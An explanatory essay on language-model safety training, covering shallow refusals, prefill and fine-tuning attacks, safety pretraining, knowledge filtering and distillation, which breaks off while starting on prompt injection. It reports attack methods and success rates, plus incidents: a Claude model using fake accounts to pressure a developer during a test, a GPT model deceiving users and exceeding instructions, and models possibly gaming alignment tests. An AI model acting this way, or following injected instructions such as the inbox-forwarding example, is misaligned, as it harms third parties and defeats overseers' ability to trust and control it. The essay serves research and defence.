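$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

This is because the objective equals $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest when $\pi=\pi^*$. So the ideal new model gives each answer its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, divided by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to one.

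Suppose a harmful answer had a probability of 0.001 and gets a reward of −5, with $\beta=1$. Its new probability, before the division, is

$$0.001\times e^{-5}\approx 0.001\times 0.0067\approx 0.000007.$$

If all other answers have a reward of zero, the division changes almost nothing. In a million such requests, the harmful answer would appear about 7 times instead of 1,000.

The probability never reaches zero, because $e^{r/\beta}$ is positive for any finite reward. This is only weak evidence that post-training can do no more than hide behaviour, though people sometimes treat it as proof. A transformer gives every token some positive probability however its developers train it, so changing the pretraining data would not produce a zero either. With $\beta=0.1$, the same reward would multiply the old probability by $e^{-50}$, or about $2\times10^{-22}$, which is zero for any practical purpose.

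More importantly, the formula assumes that training gives every answer to every request its ideal probability, while real training adjusts shared weights for a limited number of steps on a limited set of requests. The reward is also only a model's prediction of what people would prefer, so training makes a harmful answer more likely if that prediction is too high.

The gap between the formula and real training is clearest when a harmful answer has already begun. Say that after the words "Step 1: Gather" the old model would break off and refuse 1% of the time, and that refusing at this point earns 0 while continuing earns −5. The formula applies to continuations too, so with $\beta=1$ the ideal model would refuse with probability

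$$\frac{0.01}{0.01+0.99\,e^{-5}}\approx 0.60.$$

Real models did much worse than this.

### Safety in the first few tokens

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, tested Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-1.1-7B-IT on 330 harmful requests and used GPT-4 to judge the answers. 96.1% of Llama's answers began with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and 96.7% of Gemma's began with "I am unable".

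The pretrained versions of Llama and Gemma, which had no safety training, gave far fewer harmful answers when their answers had to begin "I apologize, but I cannot". Llama's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, and Gemma's from 85.4% to 1.0%. The pretrained models had already learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues, so safety training could succeed by changing only how answers begin.

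Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between the safety-trained model's predictions and the pretrained model's at each token of harmful answers. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards, so safety training had changed relatively little about how a harmful answer would continue once it had begun.

As a simplified example, suppose safety training cuts the probability of a harmful answer's first token from 0.9 to 0.0001 and changes nothing after it. The whole answer becomes 9,000 times less likely, so the model would do very well on an ordinary safety test. But an attacker who can supply the first token is as likely to get the rest of the answer as before the training. Anyone can supply it to a downloaded model, and some companies' interfaces have allowed this too. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first 5 tokens of a harmful answer, attacks on Llama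 succeeded 42.1% of the time, and with 40 tokens they succeeded 57.0% of the time.

"Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep" traces this shallowness to what the model sees in training. People who write example refusals don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. In RLHF the model learns from its own answers, and once nearly all of them open with a refusal, harmful openings hardly ever occur. The reward model can then rarely penalise what would follow them.

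### Training models to stop partway

That explanation suggests a remedy, which Qi and colleagues tried on the finished Llama model. They wrote 256 examples in which a harmful answer begins and then breaks off into a refusal. During training, the refusal came at the start half the time, as usual, and after 1 to 100 harmful tokens the other half. They mixed in harmless requests with the model's original answers to preserve its other skills.

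| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the first 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Supply the first 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Add a computer-optimised string to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Change how the program picks tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

Making the model safer slightly reduced its general helpfulness. In a test, judges preferred its answers to a reference model's 51.8% of the time before the change and 49.5% after.

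The results in the first two rows are the least surprising, because the attack closely resembles the new training examples. The optimised string is a better test of whether the training generalised, and it still worked on almost a fifth of the requests.

Later work has extended this approach. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how strongly they suppress unsafe tokens. Between token positions 20 and 100 of an answer, average suppression across three models was 2.7 times as strong as with a standard method. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that a model's internal state differs increasingly between harmful and harmless answers as the answer goes on. This difference is hard to read from the answer's own tokens but becomes clear if one inserts the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn.

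So the models had learned to recognise harm deep into an answer but did not reliably act on it. This suggests that shallowness is a fault in the training method, which developers can reduce without repeating pretraining.

### Harmless training that weakens refusals

Companies often adapt a finished model to their own work by training it on their own data. This benign fine-tuning rewards the model for predicting, say, good summaries. Nothing in the calculation refers to refusals, so nothing keeps them in place. Qi and colleagues measured the attack success rate on plain harmful requests before and after:

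| Fine-tuned on | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| Summaries of conversations | 23.4% | 2.0% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 2.8% |
| School mathematics problems | 3.3% | 2.9% |

The damage was serious in two of the six cases and slight in the rest. Deliberate attacks cause serious damage far more reliably. After six training steps on 100 harmful examples, Llama's rate rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were again in the first few tokens.

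Qi and colleagues therefore tried protecting those tokens during fine-tuning. Their method multiplies the usual training adjustment at position $t$ by a weight

$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+(p_{\text{new}}/p_{\text{old}})^{\beta_t}},$$

where $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the probabilities of the training token before fine-tuning and now. The weight starts at 1. When a token has become ten times as likely as it was, the weight is about 0.02 for $\beta_t=2$, the setting for the second to fifth tokens, and 0.89 for $\beta_t=0.1$, the setting after the fifth. Training can therefore change the body of an answer freely but soon stops changing its opening.

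With this method, the attack with 100 harmful examples raised Llama's rate to only 4.6%, and fine-tuning on summaries raised it to 3.2%. Performance on the new tasks was mostly similar to ordinary fine-tuning, though Llama's accuracy in mathematics was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. A company that runs a fine-tuning service can impose this method on its customers, but someone who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

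Benign fine-tuning still weakens safety in newer experiments. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model standard safety post-training and then trained it on mathematics problems. Its average attack success rate over four tests rose by 11.58 percentage points. The rise was 5.00 points for a similar model that had also learned from a teacher with safety pretraining.

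Safety checks added to existing C++ code are easier to maintain than a model's safety training. Google's hardened library applies its checks to any new code compiled with it, and adding a feature doesn't switch off the checks elsewhere. Whoever fine-tunes a model has to test its refusals again in case fine-tuning has weakened them, and perhaps repeat the safety training.

### Whether models return to their pretraining

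Safety training may erode through accidental damage, or because a fine-tuned model tends to go back towards its pretrained behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue for the second explanation in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, and call this tendency elasticity.

One theory treats a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. The theory predicts that if a model is trained on a large dataset and a small one, and then on a little new data, its performance on each of the original datasets will change in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Pretraining data is vastly larger than safety data. If it were 10,000 times larger, behaviour learned from the safety data would change roughly 10,000 times as fast as behaviour learned in pretraining.

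The proof assumes that the model learns all the data together. In practice, safety training comes after pretraining, and a small amount of it can turn a model that usually complies with harmful requests into one that almost never does. Dataset size alone doesn't determine behaviour, so the factor of 10,000 shouldn't be taken literally.

In a more direct test of the idea, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each at three points along the way. They then trained earlier versions on the answers of later ones, and later versions on the answers of earlier ones. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three datasets. Some gaps were large, such as 0.159 against 0.202, and others were negligible, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. However, the two directions use different answers as targets, and the earlier model's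 answers may simply be easier to predict.

In another experiment, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe examples, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models with more safe training started out safer but lost their safety faster, and the decline slowed as they approached their pretrained behaviour. The effect was stronger in a 7-billion-parameter model than in smaller models from the same family, and stronger in versions of a model pretrained on more text.

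This pattern fits elasticity, but the unsafe examples also push the model towards unsafe answers, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall is a return to pretrained behaviour. Fine-tuning on neutral material would separate the two effects better. The trend with size is more worrying, since frontier models are far larger and have far more pretraining. But Ji and colleagues lacked the resources to test the effect over the whole course of pretraining and alignment, and comparisons among models of up to 7 billion parameters are weak evidence of what would happen in the largest ones.

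### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that the new data never mentions. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained models to complete programming tasks with insecure code. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes how this training could make a model broadly misaligned on open-ended questions about power, harm and society. Researchers call the effect emergent misalignment.

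The affected models may still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so a developer who checks only the attack success rate could conclude that the safety training was still intact.

Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations of extreme sports, in models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. In one case, a change as small as a single rank-1 adapter was enough. Such an adapter changes a table of weights by adding the product of one column of numbers and one row, so in a 4,096 by 4,096 table, 8,192 trained numbers alter nearly 17 million weights.

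Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, investigated why the effect is strong on some questions and weak on others. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. This held for both the pretrained model and the version already trained to follow instructions. They also varied the training schedule, but no strong run learned the narrow task equally well while staying better aligned. What a model learned in pretraining seems to influence which answers later training damages.

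These results complicate the argument of Williams-King and colleagues that safety examples can never cover all the inputs a model may receive. Training clearly affects behaviour well beyond its examples. Good behaviour can generalise too, since models also refuse requests that weren't in the training set. But developers can't yet reliably predict how far the effects of training will extend, or whether they will make behaviour better or worse.

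### What post-training achieves

Despite these failures, post-training is effective against direct requests for harmful content. On the 330 requests, it cut harmful answers from 68.6% to none for Llama and from 85.4% to 2.1% for Gemma. This is a very large improvement against most people who want something dangerous from a chatbot, because they simply ask for it. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) likewise found that a standard post-trained model with 1.7 billion parameters complied with almost no direct harmful requests.

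Most of the other behaviour that users value also comes from post-training. A pretrained model continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training makes it answer, follow instructions and admit when it doesn't know something. Researchers who move safety into pretraining still rely on post-training, and Shang and colleagues gave all their models the same safety post-training before comparing them.

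Safety training after pretraining is also faster and cheaper than changing pretraining itself. Li and colleagues trained on 100 billion tokens to test one change to pretraining, whereas Qi and colleagues used 256 safety examples to repair much of a finished model's weakness. If a new jailbreak appears, a developer can add examples of it and train again.

It is harder to establish whether this steady revision makes each generation of models safer. One comparison comes from a cybersecurity exercise that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access and without its usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people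 and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

Newer Claude models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of being in a test. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), found that the newer models stated more often that they were being tested. It also found that Mythos 5 often called such an attack harmful when asked separately, but telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. The model could recognise harm without acting on that knowledge, as with the half-finished harmful answers.

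Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, raises a similar doubt about the alignment scores that companies publish, because training may have taught the models to game those tests. Cotra also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a series of incidents in 2026. Reinforcement learning also supplies much of the models' new skill, so a company that speeds it up may add problems faster than it removes them.

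### How far developers and reviewers trust it

On misalignment, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that has gone unnoticed. The listed limitations include the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. Anthropic had also become slightly less confident. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company's rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low".

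METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of the report in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

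The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR says the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions stayed the same. The review's criticism is therefore more informative than its reassurance, which depends on evidence that Anthropic selected. Limited capability is also a fragile protection, in the sense that Jacobs and colleagues use for software defences, because developers are working hard to remove it.

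A few weeks earlier, OpenAI's tests had already stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed the decision on 28 September. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking back. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model was supposed to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. A tendency to exceed instructions does more damage in such a model because nobody is watching each step.

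The decision is good evidence that a leading company can put alignment test results ahead of a launch date. It is also evidence that OpenAI, despite years of post-training experience, could not reliably produce the behaviour it wanted and found this out only by testing the finished model. But the delay was short, and by November OpenAI had released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra (Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #195*, 2026).

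## Safety data during pretraining

Developers might prevent some faults from forming by changing the pretraining data instead of correcting the model afterward. Changing the data also allows the most direct comparison between adding safety early and adding it late, because researchers can add the same safety material at different points in otherwise similar training runs.

The approach goes back to *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* by Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023). Their method, conditional training, marks each passage by how well it fits human preferences. The model still learns from bad text but also learns to tell it from good text, so users can ask for the good kind. With models of about 100 million parameters, conditional training gave less toxic text than fine-tuning did. Korbak's thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), also compared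 introducing this feedback at different points in pretraining. Under hostile prompts, models that had it throughout always did better than models that had it only for the last 330 million tokens, and usually did better than models that had it for the last 1.6 billion.

### Ways to change the text

Researchers have since tried many other changes. Suppose the raw data includes a web page that explains how to break into a house. The model could train on any of these instead:

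| Method | What the model trains on |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Nothing from this page |
| Rewriting | An article about burglary that explains the harm it does |
| Refusals | A dialogue in which one person asks for help with a burglary and the other declines and says why |
| Moral education | An essay on why burglary is wrong |
| Tagging | The original page, with a warning marker scattered through it |
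| Safety reflections | The original page, with a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" after each short stretch |

Developers can also leave the page alone and add new text in which AI systems behave well.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) built large datasets for the first five methods. Their classifiers score each page from 0 (safest) to 5. A language model rewrites pages with scores of 1 to 3 and turns the worst pages into refusals and moral lessons. Rewriting keeps facts that filtering would lose. For example, a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what lynchings were.

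### Starting after 0%, 20% or 60%

Sam and colleagues used these datasets for their timing experiment. Before the safety data was introduced, each model trained only on text the classifiers rated safe. A fourth model trained on safe text for all 600 billion tokens.

The best starting point depended on how the researchers chose tokens from the finished model's probabilities. Under ordinary decoding, which here chose each token at random from the ten most likely, the base models that started 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining complied with the fewest harmful requests, and the model that saw only safe text complied with the most. Starting in the middle also worked best after standard post-training. After a further round of harmless training on mathematics problems, starting at about 20% was safest.

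The other decoding method was the search that uses the warning marker, which here kept ten candidates and discarded the riskier half at each step. With this search, starting at 0% worked best on all three versions of the model, presumably because the model had longer to learn what the marker goes with. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activity also separated harmful from safe text most cleanly when the markers were present from the start.

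One result doesn't fit this pattern. When attackers added a computer-optimised string to the request, the marker-guided search resisted the attack much better in models that had started at 20% or 60%. The timing made no noticeable difference to this attack under ordinary decoding.

Starting early did not make the models less capable. The average below covers seven standard tests, two of which the table also lists separately:

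| Safety data starts after | Tokens still to come | Average | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Mathematics (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 600 billion | 37.2% | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| 20% | 480 billion | 36.7% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 60% | 240 billion | 35.6% | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| Never | 0 | 36.1% | 6.0% | 4.9% |

The second column shows the experiment's main weakness. A model that starts on safety data earlier also sees more of it, so the experiment varies timing and quantity together. Sam and colleagues reply that more safety data did not consistently make models safer, since starting at 20% or 60% often worked better than starting at 0%. That rules out quantity as the whole explanation, but it doesn't measure the effect of timing alone. A better experiment would give every model the same number of safety tokens and vary only the point at which they appear in training.

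The models that started "late", at 60%, had trained on safe text for the first 360 billion tokens, whereas a developer who wants to repair an existing model usually has one trained on the ordinary web. The experiment therefore supports teaching a model general language before teaching it about harm, but gives much less support to the idea that developers can train on anything first and add safety later.

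### Why safe text alone did worse

It seems odd that removing harmful text would make a model less safe, but Maini and colleagues found the same thing. They added one kind of data at a time, gave every model the same safety post-training, trained each on mathematics problems and then measured the attack success rate:

| Pretraining data | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
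| Safest text and rewritten text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning markers | 8.4% |

Maini and colleagues suggest that a model cannot learn how to respond to harmful text if it has never seen any. The rise from 38.8% to 43.8% is small enough that it might not recur in another pair of training runs. The later drops are larger, and they all came from adding something.

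The researchers also tested whether the markers could be added as late as fine-tuning. Models with markers in pretraining had an attack success rate of about 8%, against about 30% for a normally pretrained model that first met the markers in fine-tuning. The gap suggests that starting early helps, but the markers' timing may account for only part of it, because the 8% matches the rate for the model that also had the rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons.

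In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on different mixtures of clean and toxic text. More toxic text made the base model more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove afterwards.

The reason lies in how a model represents concepts. Roughly, if toxicity corresponds to a direction $v$ in the model's internal activity $h$, a developer can make the output less toxic by replacing $h$ with $h-\alpha v$ during generation, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. But if the model has seen few toxic examples, $v$ may also carry information about, say, medicine or slang, and subtracting it damages harmless answers. With more toxic text in pretraining, the direction for toxicity overlapped less with other concepts, so subtracting it could remove more toxicity for the same loss of general ability.

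This is evidence for combining early and late measures, since the toxic text helped only because a later step removed the toxicity. If a company had released the base model without that step, adding the toxic text would have made things worse.

### Removing dangerous knowledge

Filtering works much better when the aim is to keep particular knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing text related to biological weapons. They wanted a safeguard that would survive retraining by anyone who downloads the weights.

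The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen", and passes any document with fewer than two of them. This step passes more than 90% of the text with little computation. A small classifier then checks the rest, which took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more listed words, about 8% of the total.

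The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics and did about as well as an unfiltered model on other topics. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology papers in 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Harmless training on Wikipedia text also quickly undid one of the best of those later safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

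The attack was small in absolute terms, taking about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 training steps could probably run thousands more. They think finding good training material would be harder. The researchers who made the biology dataset and related tests reported spending more than $200,000 on them.

A model can also use knowledge from its prompt that it didn't learn in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a scientific abstract containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models answered dangerous questions well. An AI agent with a search tool could find such text by itself. Circuit breaking, a later training step that scrambles a model's internal activity on dangerous text, largely prevented the models from using the abstracts. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and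 supplied the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for biology because exact scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a filter can remove most of their sources. They suggest it doesn't work for refusals because being rude or going along with a bad request requires no exact facts, and a model can learn either behavior from almost anywhere in its training data.

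That distinction is useful but imperfect, because a model can work out some dangerous facts from harmless ones. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues trained small models on an invented world of drugs and their effects. They counted it as safe to state that a drug causes heart failure, since patients need to know about side effects, but harmful to answer a request for a drug that causes it. They removed every text that went from a harmful effect back to its cause, but the model could still reverse the remaining facts. It gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time when the attacker supplied the first word, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing all mention of harmful effects brought both figures close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73.5% to 53.9%.

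Real biology is messier than this invented world, and working out how to make a weapon takes more than reversing one sentence. Still, filtering is likely to become harder as models get better at reasoning, because the filter will have to remove more of the facts from which a model could derive the dangerous ones. By 2025 several leading companies had mentioned filtering their pretraining data for harmful content, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what it removed or how it checked the result.

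### Safety reflections, early and late

Li, Tang and colleagues concluded that developers should also teach a model to check what it writes. They used a small classifier to rate the safety of each stretch of up to about 100 words in 100 billion tokens of web text, and inserted the resulting label after the stretch. After each "unsafe" label, they added an end-of-text marker. The model learned from this text to write a safety label every few sentences and to stop after an "unsafe" one. Post-training used examples in the same format.

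They also tried the reflections in only one of the two stages. The table gives the share of harmful requests with which each 1.7-billion-parameter model complied under attack:

| Reflections in | Attacker supplies the start of the answer | Attacker adds an optimised string |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.2% | 21.2% |
| Pretraining only | 65.5% | 22.4% |
| Post-training only | 17.7% | 4.9% |
| Both | 7.5% | 2.9% |

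Adding reflections only in pretraining did not help against these attacks, because ordinary post-training taught the model to answer without reflections. Adding them only in post-training gave about 80% of the total improvement against the first attack. A developer with a finished base model can therefore get most of this protection late, even though the method was meant to move safety earlier.

The early reflections mattered more when an attacker trained the model on harmful examples. A model that had learned to reflect only in post-training quickly lost the habit. When the model had learned it in both pretraining and post-training, the attack success rate stayed at 7%. But that result assumed the attacker was using a company's fine-tuning service, where the company could mix in a few of its own examples and make every answer start with a reflection. Without those two measures, the rate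 rose to 79.5%. Early reflections therefore offer little protection against someone who downloads the weights and deliberately retrains the model, whereas early filtering of biology text offers a good deal.

The advantage of including reflections in both pretraining and post-training held from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, but models with reflections only in post-training got better at recognising harmful text as they grew, and closed part of the gap. Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that larger models may need reflections only in a later part of pretraining.

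They also tested SafeLM, the model that Maini and colleagues built and released. Like the others, it refused nearly all direct harmful requests, but its attack success rate rose above 75% after harmful fine-tuning. It also refused some harmless requests, such as one for a Japan travel itinerary in Shakespearean style, which it said would be culturally inappropriate. Maini and colleagues had found little excessive refusal in their main test for it, so the result may depend on which requests are used.

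### Text about AI systems that behave well

Refusing to help a burglar is a narrow kind of safety. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) studied behaviour closer to what people fear from advanced AI, such as deceiving developers or avoiding shutdown. The web contains a lot of fiction and research about AI systems that do these things. A model that predicts how "an AI assistant" would act might base its predictions on this text.

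The researchers wrote 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers then trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different data. For some models, the data included extra articles, stories and lecture notes about AI systems in similar situations, which made up about 1% of the text. To test whether any effect would extend to situations these documents didn't cover, the researchers wrote none for 1,503 of the questions.

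| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, situations covered by extra text | Misaligned choices, other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

The last row is the most important, and the 6% is better evidence than the 9% because it comes from situations the model had not practised. Adding good examples again worked better than removing bad ones. The evidence that stories about bad AI make models worse is weaker. Guessing at random between two answers would give 50%, so the ordinary model's 45% may mostly mean it had no clear preference. The extra stories about misaligned AI changed that figure only slightly, and had no effect in situations they didn't cover.

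The benefit of the good examples lasted through post-training. When a prompt also asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. After post-training, the model trained on extra stories about misaligned AI was also better aligned than the ordinary one. This fits the finding of Li, Chen and colleagues that later training can more easily remove a fault that was common in the model's earlier training data.

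Tice and colleagues then tried adding the good examples late. One model received them only in the last tenth of its training. Another finished pretraining on ordinary text, then received them in an extra billion tokens, half of which repeated earlier material. After post-training, the second model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on good examples throughout, although the second model had received only about a tenth as many. Before post-training, adding the examples late had worked better than including them throughout.

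This is the best evidence against the view that such behaviour has to be present from the first token. It was a retrofit in the ordinary sense, since the base model was complete and its developers had trained it on unfiltered text. The late version also lost less capability, averaging 47% on seven tests, compared with 49% for the ordinary model and 45% for the version with good examples throughout. Tice and colleagues ran each version only once, so differences of two points, in either alignment or capability, could be due to chance.

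The bigger doubt is whether choosing the right answer on a two-option test predicts how a model would act. These models were too weak to work as agents, so the researchers could measure only which action a model picked. The good examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment after narrow fine-tuning.

### Passing safety from one model to another

In October 2026 Shang and colleagues tested another way to add safety late. They used a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher, to see whether an ordinary model could acquire the robustness of a safety-pretrained one without repeating that model's pretraining. The teacher was SafeLM, and the first student was SmolLM2, an ordinary model of the same size and design.

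1. The student reads a prompt from the safety-pretraining data and writes its own continuation.
2. At each position $l$, the teacher reads what the student has written so far and gives its own probabilities, $q_l$, for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities, $p_l$, towards the teacher's by reducing $\sum_l D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_l\,\|\,q_l)$.
4. Ordinary instruction data, mixed in throughout, preserves the student's other skills.

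The researchers then trained each model on mathematics problems to see how much safety would survive:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Average capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with safety pretraining | 0.16% | 0.80% | 27.4% |
| SmolLM2, safety post-training only | 2.58% | 14.16% | 48.0% |
| SmolLM2, trained on the teacher's own text | 0.31% | 15.47% | 46.5% |
| SmolLM2, corrected on its own text | 0.16% | 5.16% | 48.2% |

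The student that got corrections on its own text kept about two thirds of the teacher's advantage over ordinary post-training. Imitating the teacher's text gave no lasting benefit. The likely reason, similar to the cause of shallow refusals, is that the teacher rarely starts a harmful answer, so its text doesn't show the student how to get out of one. When the teacher was instead an ordinary model with safety post-training, the student's attack success rate rose to 15.82% after the mathematics training.

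Safety data did not badly damage capability when Sam and colleagues compared models trained for equally long. The table seems to show otherwise because it compares SafeLM, trained on only 600 billion tokens, with SmolLM2, trained on about 11 trillion.

Some of the protection did not transfer. Two larger students from Meta's Llama family divide text into tokens differently from the teacher, so the researchers had to match up the two sets of tokens. After mathematics training, the attack success rate was 11.9% for the 8-billion-parameter student, against 16.7% with post-training alone, a much smaller gain than SmolLM2's. Under deliberate attack, the SmolLM2 student was no safer than a model with ordinary post-training once a fifth of the fine-tuning data was harmful, whereas the teacher still complied with only 23.2% of harmful requests.

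Shang and colleagues also used one of the models from *Deep Ignorance*, which lacked dangerous biology knowledge, to train a student model that had it. The student's score on a biology test fell to 31.3%, where guessing would give about 25%, and rose only to 32.0% after mathematics training. A standard method of removing knowledge initially lowered the score further, to 28.1%, but it then rose to 36.3%. However, mathematics problems are a mild test. O'Brien and colleagues had tried to restore the knowledge with biology papers, and nobody has yet reported whether the student would still lack the knowledge after that.

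These results weaken the case for building safety into every model from the start. Once someone had pretrained one small model for safety, others could add part of the benefit late to models up to nearly five times its size. The evidence so far comes from a single safety-pretrained teacher, and the method needs the prompts from that teacher's training data, which a company might not publish.

### Small models and expensive experiments

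None of these experiments used a model larger than 8 billion parameters, and they suggest different answers about whether early safety data matters more in larger models. Ji and colleagues found that larger models returned to their pretrained behaviour more readily, which would make early safety data more important. But the reflections that Li, Tang and colleagues added only in post-training also became more effective with model size, which would make early safety data less important. Because the models were all small, neither trend is a good basis for predicting a frontier model's behaviour.

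The experiments also mostly measured refusals and factual knowledge. Tice and colleagues came closest to measuring goals, but they tested a model's choice between two written options, which is very different from the behaviour that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. An agent that works for hours has many more chances to deceive its users or exceed its instructions, and safety data in pretraining may or may not affect its behaviour.

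Testing this on a large model would be expensive. Each of Sam and colleagues' pretraining runs used 32 H100 processors for six or seven days, or about 5,000 processor-hours, while fine-tuning one of the resulting models took about 16 processor-hours. Tice and colleagues' larger models took about 20,000 processor-hours each. At $2 per processor-hour, one of these larger models would cost $40,000, and a run with a thousand times as much computing would cost $40 million. A company could hardly repeat such a run four times to find the best starting point.

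A developer could add text at the end with little extra computing. If computing grows in proportion to the number of tokens, the extra billion tokens that Tice and colleagues used would take fewer than 40 of those 20,000 hours, not counting the work of writing the documents. The developer could try several versions on the same base model and keep the best.

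## Separating instructions from data in a transformer

Safety data changes how a model responds to a request, but it doesn't identify who made the request. Suppose a user asks an AI agent to read out the latest email, and the email contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent obeys, it has followed a prompt injection, which is text in the material a model is processing that the model treats as if it came from its user or developer. *The Instruction Hierarchy*, an OpenAI paper (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), uses a similar example. Prompt injection exploits a weakness in the model's architecture, and that weakness is the closest thing in a language model to a memory error.

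### One sequence and one sum

The email and the instructions reach the model in one sequence of tokens, separated only by special markers. For each token, the model looks up an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Instructional Segment Embedding* that the embedding depends only on the token, so the word "forward" gets the same numbers whether the user or the stranger wrote it.

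Attention then mixes information from different positions. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split the calculation at position $i$ into two parts:

$$h_i=\sum_{j\in T} a_{ij}v_j+\sum_{j\in U} a_{ij}v_j$$

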